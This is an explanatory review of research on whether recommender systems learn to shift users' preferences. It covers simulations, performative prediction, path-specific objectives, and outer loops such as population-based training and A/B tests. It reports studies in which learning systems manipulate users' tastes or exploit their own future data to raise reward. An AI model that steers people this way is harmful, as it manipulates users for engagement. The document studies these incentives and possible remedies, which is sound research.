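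Planning ahead made little difference in a simulation from *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2024). Each user has an opinion between 0 and 1, which is influenced by other users, the recommended items and the user's own starting opinion. The recommender shows everyone the same item and earns more engagement the closer that item is to their opinions. A short-sighted version always shows the average current opinion. A planning version plans 50 steps ahead, using exact information about how every user influences every other.

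Over 1,000 random networks of 20 users, the planner always earned slightly more engagement. It also shifted opinions only slightly more. The largest shift in any user's opinion, relative to the opinion that user would have reached with no recommender, was 92.5% with planning and 91.6% without. Because these percentages are relative, even a small move from 0.010 to 0.019 counts as 90%. In the most sparsely connected networks, the average shift was only 0.5%.

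The two versions diverged when Sprenger and colleagues made one of the six users a radical, who held an opinion of 0 and never changed it. The other five started between 0.59 and 0.83 and were easy to influence. Although the radical had no direct influence on the others, the planner showed content close to the radical's opinion, because once the others had moved towards it, a single item could please everyone. Compared with the short-sighted version, the planner had a 57% lower long-run engagement cost, a measure of the mismatch between items and opinions, and shifted opinions 24.9% more on average.

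So the advantage of a long horizon depended on whether some arrangement of opinions was much more profitable than the one the short-sighted system would reach anyway. In this model, there was a reason to bring people's opinions together because everyone had to see the same item. That reason wouldn't apply to a personalised feed, though others might. Sprenger and colleagues also think a real system probably couldn't achieve the planner's gains, since it would have to infer how stubborn each user is.

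### Click predictors trained on a manipulator's records

Supervised rankers are the main subject of the short-horizon defence, and Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, built a benchmark that tests them directly. It begins by showing each simulated user every item on its own, which reveals the user's initial preferences. The items with the highest click probabilities are the user's favourites. Once a recommender has run, the benchmark looks for lists that get more clicks while a smaller share of those clicks goes to favourites. The manipulation score of a list is

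exp( max{(F₀ − F)/(F₀ + F), 0} + max{(C − C₀)/(C₀ + C), 0} )

where C is the list's click rate and F the share of its clicks that go to favourites. C₀ and F₀ are the corresponding figures when the same items stand in the order of the user's initial preferences. A score of 1 means no manipulation. For sessions with several rounds, a separate measure called preference shift compares the user's ranking of favourites before and after, from 0 for no change to 1 for completely different favourites.

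Zhu and colleagues count any change in preferences that benefits the platform as manipulation, whatever caused it, so a high score doesn't prove that training rewarded the change. The manipulation score also covers influence within a single page. In one experiment, users choose between transport options, and a slow, cheap option becomes more attractive next to one that is both slower and more expensive. When the training records came from a strategy that exploited such decoys, SetRank, which processes the whole list at once, drew more clicks than DeepFM, which scores each item separately. A smaller share of SetRank's clicks went to favourites.

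Models that consider the whole list did not always score worst, though. On simulated users whose behaviour came from real search records, SetRank, which considers the whole list, scored 1.138, while DeepFM, which scores items separately, scored 1.122. LambdaFM, which also scores items separately, had the highest score among the trained models, at 1.154. A strategy that knew the simulated users perfectly and picked the order with the most clicks scored 1.384.

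The experiment most relevant to the horizon uses sessions of up to 20 rounds. Users have limited time, and high-quality items use up less of it. Users' interest in a topic changes as they see more of it. A planner chooses topics by their expected clicks over the rest of the session, while an "unbiased" strategy follows the user's initial interests. Zhu and colleagues trained two supervised click predictors on records drawn equally from these two strategies. One of the predictors took account of the user's recent clicks.

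| Recommender | Click rate | Clicks on initial favourites | Preference shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased strategy | 36.3% | 66.9% | 0.002 |
| Click predictor without recent history | 37.3% | 52.8% | 0.007 |
| Click predictor with recent history | 38.3% | 32.0% | 0.014 |
| Planner | 38.6% | 28.0% | 0.020 |

The planner gave up clicks in the first nine rounds to gain more later. Neither click predictor was trained to make this trade, since their labels covered only the immediate click. Yet the predictor with recent history ended up close to the planner on every measure. A short-sighted ranker can therefore reproduce much of a far-sighted system's effect on users if it is trained on that system's records.

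It is less clear why the predictor with more information shifted users further, even though in the three-visit example a ranker without the user's history wrongly favoured item B. The predictor with recent history may have detected each small change in interest sooner and recommended items that matched the new interest, which then grew, but the experiment can't confirm this.

Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison with simulated users based on records from games released by the Chinese company NetEase. They gathered the training data with a PPO recommender that maximised clicks. Again, the predictors given recent clicks got higher click rates and caused larger preference shifts, but the differences were small. For three types of model, recent history raised the shift from about 0.76 to about 0.77. The unbiased strategy caused a shift of 0.65, so most of the measured change did not depend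 on which model ranked the items. When most of the records came from the unbiased strategy, the predictors without recent history shifted users more.

### Users learned from data or built on language models

Newer simulators draw more on real user behaviour, but most recent studies measure engagement rather than preferences. *RecoMind* (2025) compares a long-horizon reinforcement-learning policy with a greedy one-step policy in simulated video sessions. The long-horizon policy increased videos watched by 2.9% and videos watched for at least ten seconds by 9.1%. Users also saved 4.8% more videos and hid 2.5% fewer. These gains may come from better sequences of videos for users' existing tastes.

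*Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* gives an example of how large such a gain can be when nobody's tastes change. Half of the users like items from category 1 with probability 0.95 and items from category 2 with probability 0.79. For the other half, the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.81. The system can't tell the two groups apart, and users leave for good after the first item they dislike. A myopic policy always shows category 2, which pleases 80% of new users, and each user likes about 4 items on average before leaving. Always showing category 1 drives most of the second group away at once, but the first group stays so long that the average rises to about 9.5 liked items per user.

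The long-horizon policy more than doubles the number of liked items without changing any user's preferences. But it changes which users stay on the platform, so someone who looked only at the average tastes of the remaining users might wrongly conclude that the recommender had changed what people like.

A simulator that learns from past behaviour can make a similar mistake. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trained a user model on engagement histories. It then changed some five-star ratings to one star in a category that the users loved, and the model's response to the same new item changed accordingly. The paper also let several recommendation policies interact with the model for ten turns and compared their total rewards.

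A long-horizon learner could exploit such a model, because today's recommendation becomes part of the history that determines tomorrow's response. But in real records, a one-star rating mostly reveals a dislike the person already had. A simulator trained on these records may behave as though giving the rating had caused the dislike. Zhu and colleagues' benchmark has the same problem, because the responses of its NetEase-based users depend on their past clicks. The 2026 paper describes its model as a useful stand-in for rewards, and "not an oracle for deterministic human behavior".

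Other simulators may understate how much a recommender could gain by changing users' preferences. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026) uses KuaiSim, a simulator based on usage records from a video app, and reports that simulated clicks varied little from user to user, while simulated likes were more sensitive to preferences. If users click at about the same rate whatever their tastes, a system that maximises clicks has little to gain from changing those tastes. A null result in such a simulator would therefore be weak evidence about real users.

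Simulations can also use language models to imitate people. *SimUSER* (2025) gives 50 language-model agents a recommender that shows only action and horror films. The agents rated 500 randomly chosen films after 5, 20 and 50 pages of recommendations. Ratings for action and horror tended to rise, particularly after more than 20 pages, while most very different genres tended to get lower ratings. These changes occurred with a fixed, lopsided feed and no far-sighted learner. *SimUSER* interprets them as the agents reproducing a known effect of repeated exposure, but calls for further validation. The agents might also be repeating what their training texts say about how people react.

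Neither of these newer studies tests whether a recommender's horizon affects users' tastes. *RecoMind* varies the horizon but doesn't measure tastes, and *SimUSER* measures ratings at a single horizon. Carroll and colleagues varied the horizon and measured tastes, but their users' tastes followed a formula.

### What simulated users can establish

Carroll and colleagues, and Kasirzadeh and Evans, showed that an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can learn from rewards alone to change people's tastes, if those tastes can change and changing them increases reward. The political recommender learned its three phases without anyone programming them in. Q-learning is a simple method from the 1980s, so this counts against the view that only a highly intelligent system could learn such a strategy.

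But the researchers designed the simulated users so that changing them would increase the recommender's reward. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to change users, and that not all real settings will be like this. Kasirzadeh and Evans likewise say that their simulation is less informative about how tampering would appear on a real platform. To estimate the danger there, researchers would need data from real users on how much a recommendation changes them, how long the change lasts and how many extra clicks it brings, since training on simulated users can't supply these figures.

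Most of these simulations also assume that users are passive, but real people may notice that a feed is influencing them and resist. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who respond to unwanted influence by clicking less. These users can prevent their opinions from drifting in the long run, but they eventually stop clicking and lose the benefit of the content. As with clickbait, only a recommender with a longer horizon would then have a reason to limit its influence.

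## Can a recommender change users without an incentive to?

The myopic policy in Carroll and colleagues' simulation shifted users' tastes even though its training gave no weight to later engagement. For this to happen, people only have to grow fonder of what they see often, while the recommender shows them what they already like. The recommender's own data then keep the process going:

1. The ranker estimates which topic the user is most likely to click on, and the recommender shows that topic.
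2. Seeing the topic makes the user like it a little more.
3. The user's responses enter the logs, which fill up with clicks on this topic and contain little about any other.
4. The company retrains the ranker on these logs. The estimate for the topic rises, and the recommender shows it again.

The label is the immediate click in every round, so training never gives credit for the clicks that the user's new taste brings later.

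### A two-topic example

Suppose a user clicks on topic X with probability 0.50 and on topic Y with probability 0.49. Each time the user sees a topic, their probability of clicking on it rises by 0.01, up to a ceiling of 0.80 for X and 0.95 for Y. The probability doesn't change for a topic the user doesn't see.

A greedy ranker, which considers only the next click, compares 0.50 with 0.49 and picks X. On the next visit it compares 0.51 with 0.49 and picks X again. After 30 showings, X has reached 0.80 and stays there. Y is still at 0.49, and the company has no records showing that Y would have risen to 0.95.

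A system that planned far enough ahead would show Y from the start. Y brings 0.01 fewer expected clicks than X on each of the first 31 visits, but more in total by the 40th. Over 100 visits, always showing Y brings about 84.2 clicks, compared with about 75.4 for always showing X. If the visits never end and later clicks are discounted, Y is worth more when the discount factor per visit exceeds about 0.93.

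The greedy ranker changes this user a lot, raising X's click rate by more than half. So we can't infer much from the size of a change about whether training rewarded it. The direction is more informative, as we can see by swapping the numbers.

| Version of the example | Greedy ranker takes the user to | Far-sighted system takes the user to |
|---|---|---|
| As described | X, at 0.80 | Y, at 0.95 |
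| Starting points swapped | Y, at 0.95 | Y, at 0.95 |
| Ceilings swapped | X, at 0.95 | X, at 0.95 |
| Both swapped | Y, at 0.80 | X, at 0.95 |

The greedy ranker always ends on the topic that was ahead at the start, while the far-sighted system always ends on the topic with the higher ceiling. This suggests a way to test whether a recommender has an incentive to change users. If it has none, the direction of change should follow users' starting tastes, and altering only the later payoff should make no difference.

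The test works best in simulations, where researchers can set the rewards. On a real platform nobody knows the ceilings, and the topic people prefer at first may also be the one that yields the most reward later. Both kinds of system would then move users the same way, as in the two middle rows of the table.

Random exploration complicates the test further. If the recommender happens to show Y on the first two visits, Y rises to 0.51 and the greedy ranker keeps showing it. If each showing of Y added 0.03 instead of 0.01, a single chance showing at the start would put Y ahead. A greedy ranker that explores will therefore tend to settle on topics that people come to like quickly, even though training never rewards it for changing what they like. To avoid mistaking this for an incentive, the test has to vary the ceilings while keeping the speed of change the same.

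### How far the loop can run

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied what happens when tastes have no ceiling. They represent a user's interest in each item as a number, positive for liking and negative for dislike. If μₜ is the list of a user's interests at time t, the interests are weakly degenerate when

lim sup ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = ∞

which means that they keep reaching new record distances from where they began, though they may come back in between. They are strongly degenerate when the distance itself tends to infinity, so that they eventually leave every neighbourhood of the starting point for good.

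Jiang and colleagues prove that weak degeneracy occurs if the recommender keeps showing an item and the user's interest in that item always has some chance of rising when above a certain threshold and of falling when below it. Strong degeneracy occurs if, in addition, each change in interest is limited in size and extreme interests become more extreme at some minimum average rate. Neither result depends on what the recommender maximises, so under these conditions even random recommendations make interests degenerate, though slowly.

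Their simulation compares five recommenders, each of which picks five items out of 100 at each of 5,000 steps. Clicking an item changes the user's interest in it by an amount fixed for that item, and seeing it without clicking changes interest by the same amount in the opposite direction. One recommender, the Oracle, is given the user's exact current interests and shows the five items that interest the user most. Another, the Optimal Oracle, shows the items for which a click raises interest most, regardless of current interest, which maximises clicks in the long run.

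The Optimal Oracle changed users' interests by far the fastest because it looks ahead. The Oracle came next, followed by two bandit algorithms that had to learn from clicks, then random recommendations. Although the Oracle had no incentive to change users, it still did so faster than the bandits. Knowing users' current interests better can speed up the feedback loop, so making a myopic ranker more accurate doesn't necessarily make it safer.

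Small random errors in the Oracle's scores made interests change faster, while larger errors slowed the change. Jiang and colleagues explain that randomness can lead the system to show items that the user comes to like faster than the Oracle's usual choices, as exploration did in the two-topic example. The best remedies they found were continuous exploration and a stock of items that grows at least in proportion to time. With such a stock, interests no longer changed without limit under random recommendations or either bandit, but they still did under both oracles.

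Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) object in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* that this model treats items as unrelated, whereas real recommenders use a person's response to one item to predict their response to similar ones. They study matrix factorisation, a common method that describes each user and each item by a list of numbers. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products to get a score. It then converts the score into a predicted probability that the user will like the item.

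In this model, users like items with positive scores more than the system predicts, and items with negative scores less. If the user's sensitivity is 0.5, for example, an item the system gives a 62% chance of being liked has a true chance of about 79%. The system raises its estimate, but the higher score also makes the user like the item more, so a gap remains. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that if the items are varied enough, these corrections can stop only for a user with no preferences. For everyone else, the inferred preferences grow stronger at every step.

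The system is trained with ordinary log loss on the user's present response, so preferences grow stronger even though it gets no credit for later clicks. However, this result depends heavily on the assumption that the user's true preferences are always slightly stronger than the system predicts. The model defines those preferences by their distance from the system's score, so users have no independent tastes to limit this growth. If preferences had ceilings like those in the two-topic example, they would stop growing.

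The paper also simulates a platform on which 1% of the items are problematic. Users inclined to like such items became increasingly likely to see one, even when only 0.1% of the items were problematic. Ordinary items that resembled the problematic ones led these users to them.

### An experiment on Facebook videos

Kalimeris and colleagues, three of whom worked at Facebook, also ran an experiment on one of its video recommenders. They used a classifier to find users for whom borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allowed, made up more than 25% of the videos seen over a week. For about 37,000 of these users, they multiplied the scores of borderline nudity videos by 0.1. A control group of the same size kept the normal ranking.

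Over three weeks, the treated users saw progressively less of this material than the control group, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. Kalimeris and colleagues conclude that such echo chambers can give users a bad experience and that countering them can help.

The experiment measured what people saw and how they responded, but not what they wanted, so we can't tell from it whether the recommender had strengthened anyone's taste for these videos, or whether the taste faded when the videos became rarer. The rise in interactions is some evidence against the idea that the recommender showed the videos because they increased engagement over time, since showing fewer should then have reduced engagement. But the ranker may have been predicting something other than likes and comments, such as watch time, and three weeks is a short period.

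### A loop that settles

Users' tastes may also settle. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) models a user whose tastes shift towards each item recommended, though the effect weakens over time. It analyses a bandit algorithm that assumes these tastes never change. The algorithm estimates how much the user likes each kind of item and recommends highly rated items more often.

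They show that the process can settle only where the algorithm's estimate equals the user's actual tastes. There, the user's tastes also equal the average of the items the algorithm recommends to someone with those tastes. The algorithm therefore ends up right about the user despite its false assumption, but partly because the user has changed to fit the recommendations. A company that saw its prediction errors shrink could easily conclude that it had discovered what its users wanted all along.

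The parameter *a* controls how strongly the algorithm favours the items it rates highest, and this affects where a user's tastes end up. In an example with three items, users with three different starting tastes all ended at the same point when *a* was 7, but at different points when *a* was 8. The range of items on offer decides the outcome when *a* is low enough for the algorithm to explore a lot, while the user's initial tastes decide it when the algorithm explores little. The algorithm never compares the end points by how many clicks they would bring. The two-topic test therefore needs a qualification: a recommender without an incentive to change users may also move everyone's tastes towards the middle of the range of items it offers.

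How fast users changed relative to the algorithm affected the path but not the possible end points. With several users, one user's tastes could also influence another's through the recommender. In one simulation, two of the three users had almost identical descriptions in the system. When one of them made 49% of all visits and the other 2%, the algorithm had too little data to tell them apart and gave them similar recommendations. When both visited often, it learned to tell them apart, and their tastes developed differently.

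Lankireddy and colleagues distinguish this process from another that is also called a feedback loop, in which the training data become lopsided but users stay the same. In the two-topic example, the greedy ranker would still show only X, and the logs would still contain only X, even if seeing X and Y had no effect on the user. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) gives the example of a film recommender that learns from responses to its own recommendations, wrongly infers that two users have the same preferences, and recommends increasingly similar films to them. A narrowing feed is therefore not by itself evidence that anyone's tastes have changed.

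### What repeated retraining looks for

Everitt and colleagues' caution about later policies applies to all these loops. A single round of training on stored records does not reward the recommender for changing users, but a long series of rounds might conceivably amount to a search for ways to make users easier to predict. The theory of performative prediction helps settle whether it does.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, for instance, which makes default more likely. Let θ stand for the settings of a model, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using that model. The performative risk is the average loss ℓ on the data that the model itself brings about:

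PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk:

θ_opt = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

It is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that it produces:

θ_stable = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_stable)

The two formulas differ only in where the data come from. The search for an optimal model evaluates each candidate on the data that deploying it would produce, so a candidate can do well by making people more predictable. The stability condition compares all candidates on the same fixed data, so influencing people gives a candidate no advantage.

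Retraining has the same form as the condition for stability. Each round finds the best model for the data that the previous model produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

A model is stable if a round of retraining returns it unchanged. Retraining can therefore settle only on a stable model, whether or not a better one exists.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. The same mathematics can describe users who lean towards a topic (x = 1) or away from it (x = −1). Suppose their chance of clicking is 0.5 + 0.2x + 0.2θx, where the last term is the prediction's influence. The model predicts 0.5 + θx, and its loss is the squared error.

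Retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and approaches the stable model at θ = 0.25. The stable model correctly predicts a 75% chance of a click for users who lean towards the topic. The optimal model, with θ = 1/3, predicts 83% for these users, but only 77% of them click. It also predicts too few clicks from users who lean away. Its average squared error is still lower, at 0.183 against 0.188 for the stable model, because its exaggerated predictions make people's behaviour less uncertain.

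Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, explain the gap by splitting the performative risk into two parts. If φ is the model now in use and θ a possible replacement, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

where Risk(θ, D) is the average loss of model θ on data from D. They call improving the first part learning, since it means predicting people better as they are now. Improving the part in square brackets is steering, which means moving people to where the model does better.

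In the example, replacing the stable model with the optimal one raises the error on existing records by about 0.007. Once the new model is in use, its influence on users lowers the error by about 0.011, which more than offsets the rise. But retraining measures error only on existing records, so it keeps the stable model. Further training corrected the ranker that overstated item B in the three-visit example for the same reason, but here the reason holds however many times the company retrains.

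The argument also applies to the two topics. Let D(θ) be the records that a ranker eventually produces if it serves a new user from the start. A ranker that settles on X at 0.80 is stable, and so is one that settles on Y at 0.95. The average log loss is about 0.50 for the first and 0.20 for the second. Greedy retraining still stops at X, because X began 0.01 ahead. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. Similarly, the company sees nothing in the records from X that would make it doubt its ranker.

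### How good and how general are stable points?

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss is smooth and curved enough, and if small changes to the model cause only small changes in the data. Without these conditions, retraining may never converge. In their example, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half and 1 otherwise, so the retrained model's prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

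Perdomo and colleagues also prove that the stable and optimal models can be close together when predictions influence people only weakly. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that a stable model can be the worst one possible. In a simple case of the paper's construction, the data z always equal 0.75θ and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. Each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so θ shrinks towards 0. The loss in actual use is −0.25θ², which is highest when θ is 0.

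The proposed remedy is to account for the model's influence in advance. The company estimates how the data would change under different models, then chooses the model that should do best after people have responded to it. For a bank or a traffic forecaster, this may just improve predictions. But a recommender that used this method would be rewarded for steering its users, and would lose the protection that ordinary retraining provides.

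Training on older logs doesn't have this effect by itself. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves that retraining on data from several earlier versions of a model converges to a stable point in a wider range of problems than retraining on the latest data alone. This method also converged faster in the paper's experiments.

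The theory leaves out some features of recommenders. Its basic form assumes that using the same model always produces the same data, but a user's tastes depend on everything they have seen before. Kalimeris and colleagues note that many real systems, including those based on matrix factorisation, don't meet the conditions for convergence. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) points out that the theory also omits how a system turns predictions into actions, and different ways of choosing items from the same estimates can affect users differently.

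Performative risk also measures prediction error rather than clicks, so a ranker could be performatively optimal even if its users never click. But with either measure, retraining misses opportunities to steer users because each round evaluates new models only on data that already exist.

### Planning ahead without using people's preferences

Farquhar and colleagues ask whether a system could plan over a long horizon and still have no incentive to change users' preferences. They call part of a system's environment delicate if it is hard to say what state it should be in and deliberate attempts to influence it could easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example. They propose leaving the reward for everything else unchanged, but preventing the system from earning any of it by influencing the delicate part.

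They do this with a path-specific objective, which counts only the effects of an action that travel along chosen paths in a causal diagram. For a recommender, the calculation works as follows:

1. The designers choose a default policy that they trust, such as random recommendations.
2. They estimate how the user's preferences would develop under that policy.
3. The system scores each possible recommendation as if preferences would develop in this way whatever it showed.
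4. It picks the recommendation with the highest score.

This cuts the path from the recommendation through later preferences to the reward, so the system no longer has an incentive to control preferences under the control-incentive test. Unlike myopic training, it still rewards the system for other long-term effects, such as keeping users loyal through good service. If the designers can't simulate a default policy, they can use a simple rule for how preferences usually change, or hold preferences fixed at their current values.

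In a small example of how such a system behaves, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing on it, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person will stay on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short way.

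A short-sighted recommender could respond to a new interest that a user picked up elsewhere and still have no incentive to create one.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation by Krueger and colleagues, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, and those who clicked visited more often. Every ten steps, an outer process replaced the worst recommenders with copies of the best, which gave the recommenders an incentive to change users. The researchers kept the ordinary training the same and changed only how this process scored the recommenders, so that changes in users' preferences no longer raised a recommender's score.

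Over 100 simulation runs, all three ways of setting the default slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, though the random default policy slowed it slightly more. With the incentive removed, the recommenders predicted about as accurately as before, users' loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

But preferences still drifted. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because users grew more interested in anything they saw. Accurate recommenders caused more, because they showed the same topics repeatedly. Another remedy, regularly moving the recommenders between separate groups of users, reduced drift at first but led to more by the end, because it eventually made the recommenders more accurate. Jiang and colleagues similarly found that the Oracle changed users faster than recommenders with less information did.

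### Why safety also depends on the user

For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues say that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part of the environment is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. This is unrelated to performative stability, which is a property of a model. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box that opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet.

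Tastes in the two-topic example aren't stable in this sense. Suppose a far-sighted system used a path-specific objective that held tastes at their present values. It would gain nothing under this objective from building up an interest in Y, so it would choose X at 0.50 over Y at 0.49. It would choose X again on the next visit and eventually take the user to 0.80 on X, exactly as the greedy ranker does. If X were harmful, removing the incentive would not have protected the user.

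Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves and others try to influence them in many directions. But they add that this stability could fail if the content a person finds most interesting, given their current views, also radicalises them. That would be the side effect the commenter reallyeli described, and a path-specific objective does not protect against it.

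The method also has practical difficulties. Designers have to decide which states are delicate, which is partly an ethical question, and they need a way to observe preferences. Beyond a single step, they can't tell from experiments alone how much of an action's effect occurs through changes in preferences. They therefore need further assumptions or a simulator, and a simulator can be badly wrong, as Carroll and colleagues' trained network was.

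A single case in which ordinary recommendations harm people's preferences is enough to disprove stability, but Farquhar and colleagues know of no general way to prove it. They regard stability as a matter of degree that depends on facts about the particular system and its users, which an analysis of the training objective can't supply.

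## Can tuning and A/B tests restore the incentive?

Retraining gives a candidate model no credit for how it would change users, but companies also compare models by giving different versions of a recommender to real users, waiting, and keeping the version with the best results. A version that changes its users in ways that benefit the platform can be the one they keep, even if its ranker was trained only on the next click.

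An outer loop selects among models or settings based on their results, and the inner loop is the ordinary training within it. Krueger and colleagues tested whether adding an outer loop could make short-sighted learners act on a long-term incentive.

### Copying the best learners

Their main outer loop was population-based training, a method from 2017 that trains many learners in parallel. After a fixed number of training steps, called the interval, it does the following:

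1. It measures how well each learner performs.
2. It overwrites the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%.
3. It makes random changes to the learners' settings, such as how fast they learn.

Training then resumes until the next interval ends. A copy inherits the original's settings and its parameters, the numbers that hold what the model has learned. Most tuning methods adjust only the settings. Population-based training can therefore select directly for learned behaviour that changes the environment, and it repeats this selection many times in one training run.

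Krueger and colleagues designed two small problems, which they call unit tests after the short checks programmers run on software. In each one, a learner can do well in the intended way or by changing its own future data. It fails the test if it changes its future data to do well.

The first test is a prediction problem with no inputs. At each step the learner predicts two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. The variance of y₂ is always 1, and the variance of y₁ is normally σ². But y₁ is exactly 0 if the learner's previous prediction for y₂ was above 0.5, so predicting 0 for y₁ then gives no error.

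Predicting slightly more than 0.5 for y₂ adds about 0.25 to the expected error now and removes σ² from the error at the next step. If σ² is 1, always predicting zeros gives an expected error of 2 per step, while always predicting slightly more than 0.5 for y₂ gives about 1.25. Ordinary training counts only the present error, so it pushes the prediction for y₂ back towards 0.

The second test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Here the learner plays against its own previous action.

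| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last time | 0 | ½ |
| Defected last time | −1 | −½ |

Whatever the learner did last time, defecting earns ½ more now but lowers the next reward by 1. Always cooperating earns 0 per step, and always defecting earns −½. A far-sighted learner would cooperate if its discount factor were above ½. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so a properly myopic learner should defect.

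### What the outer loop changed

Learners without an outer loop passed both tests and showed almost no sign of the long-term behaviour. Under population-based training, learners often failed when the population was large. In the prisoner's dilemma, Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, and found that larger populations and shorter intervals both led to more cooperation. A large population is more likely to contain a learner that happens to cooperate a lot, and a short interval gives the outer loop more chances to copy it. The inner loop trained on the same reward throughout.

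The learners cooperated even when the outer loop compared them after every step, on the reward for that step alone. Suppose five learners are all cooperating and one switches to defecting. It earns ½ while the others earn 0, so the outer loop replaces one of them with a copy of it. On the next step the copy earns ½, but the original earns −½ because it defected on the step before. A step later both defectors earn −½, and the outer loop starts replacing them with cooperators. Selection can favour cooperation without adding up rewards over time, because a learner's reward on each step depends on what it did before.

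Krueger and colleagues also tried an outer loop that used REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to maximise total reward over the interval. It produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step. A longer horizon in the outer loop is therefore enough to cause the failures, even without population-based training.

The learner with a discount factor of 0 that failed in three of five runs had no outer loop. It used Q-learning, which here amounts to averaging the rewards that have followed each action. If past cooperation and defection were equally common whatever the learner did now, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −½. But the learner usually repeats its last action, and if it does so more than three-quarters of the time, cooperating has the higher average.

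The paper's appendix makes this result look less worrying. Q-learning failed in 10 of a larger set of 30 runs, and only because Krueger and colleagues started it with a cooperative past and an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without these, it always learned to defect. A myopic learner can therefore fail without an outer loop, but this experiment gives little reason to expect this to happen often.

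### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which gives each learner its own copy of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. When a learner cooperates, the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives in that copy next. This raises a competitor's score, so the outer loop no longer favors the cooperator.

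In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level without an outer loop. It also stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation in any run. The main exception was a population of ten learners compared after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

It did not work in their third experiment, the simulated news service that Farquhar and colleagues later used to test path-specific objectives. Each recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict which type of article a user would choose. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, with and without population-based training, which compared the recommenders' accuracy every ten steps. They left out the random changes to settings, so the outer loop only copied more accurate recommenders over less accurate ones.

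Accuracy rose faster with the outer loop. The mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. The mix of users typically collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps.

More accurate recommenders might change users more even if nothing selected them for doing so, as Jiang and colleagues' Oracle did. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders with the same accuracy. Recommenders with an outer loop caused less change than the others when accuracy was below 60%, and more when it was above 60%. They suggest that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the incentive. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiment, drift slowed when only the outer loop's method of scoring recommenders was changed, which supports the idea that selection was partly responsible.

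Context swapping had no significant effect on how much users changed under the outer loop. Without an outer loop, it made learning harder, because the separate groups of users developed different interests and a recommender that suited one group could be wrong for the next. This problem did not arise in the unit tests, where the best behaviour was the same in every copy of the environment.

The simulation is also a limited model of a platform. Krueger and colleagues built the changes in users into the simulation, and the results held only when the types of user started out about equally common and users' loyalty changed faster than their interests. The experiment shows that an outer loop can increase such changes, but it does not measure how large the effect would be on real people.

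### An A/B test as an outer loop

An A/B test assigns users at random to versions of a product and compares the outcomes. If users stay with the same version for weeks, the test resembles population-based training without context swapping, because each version keeps the users it has changed.

The three-visit example shows how this could undo the protection of myopic training. The ranker correctly predicts a 0.5 chance of a click on item A and 0.4 on item B. Suppose engineers test a version whose ranking formula multiplies the prediction for B by 1.3. B's score becomes 0.52, so the recommender shows B, and the chance of a click on B rises to 0.7 on later visits. After one visit, the new version is behind by 0.4 clicks per user to 0.5. After two visits it is ahead by 1.1 to 1.0, and after three by 1.8 to 1.5. If the test lasts that long, the engineers will launch the new version.

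Retraining wouldn't reverse this choice, because the ranker's predictions are already accurate and the multiplier is a setting that training never touches.

Large platforms make comparisons like this over several periods. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop with staff from major platforms. It reports that companies usually decide whether to launch a feature from experiments lasting one or two weeks. Teams may also have six- to twelve-month goals, which the company assesses by comparing users with a holdout group that never received the new features. A company can therefore train a ranker on immediate clicks while choosing the ranking formula partly for its results months later.

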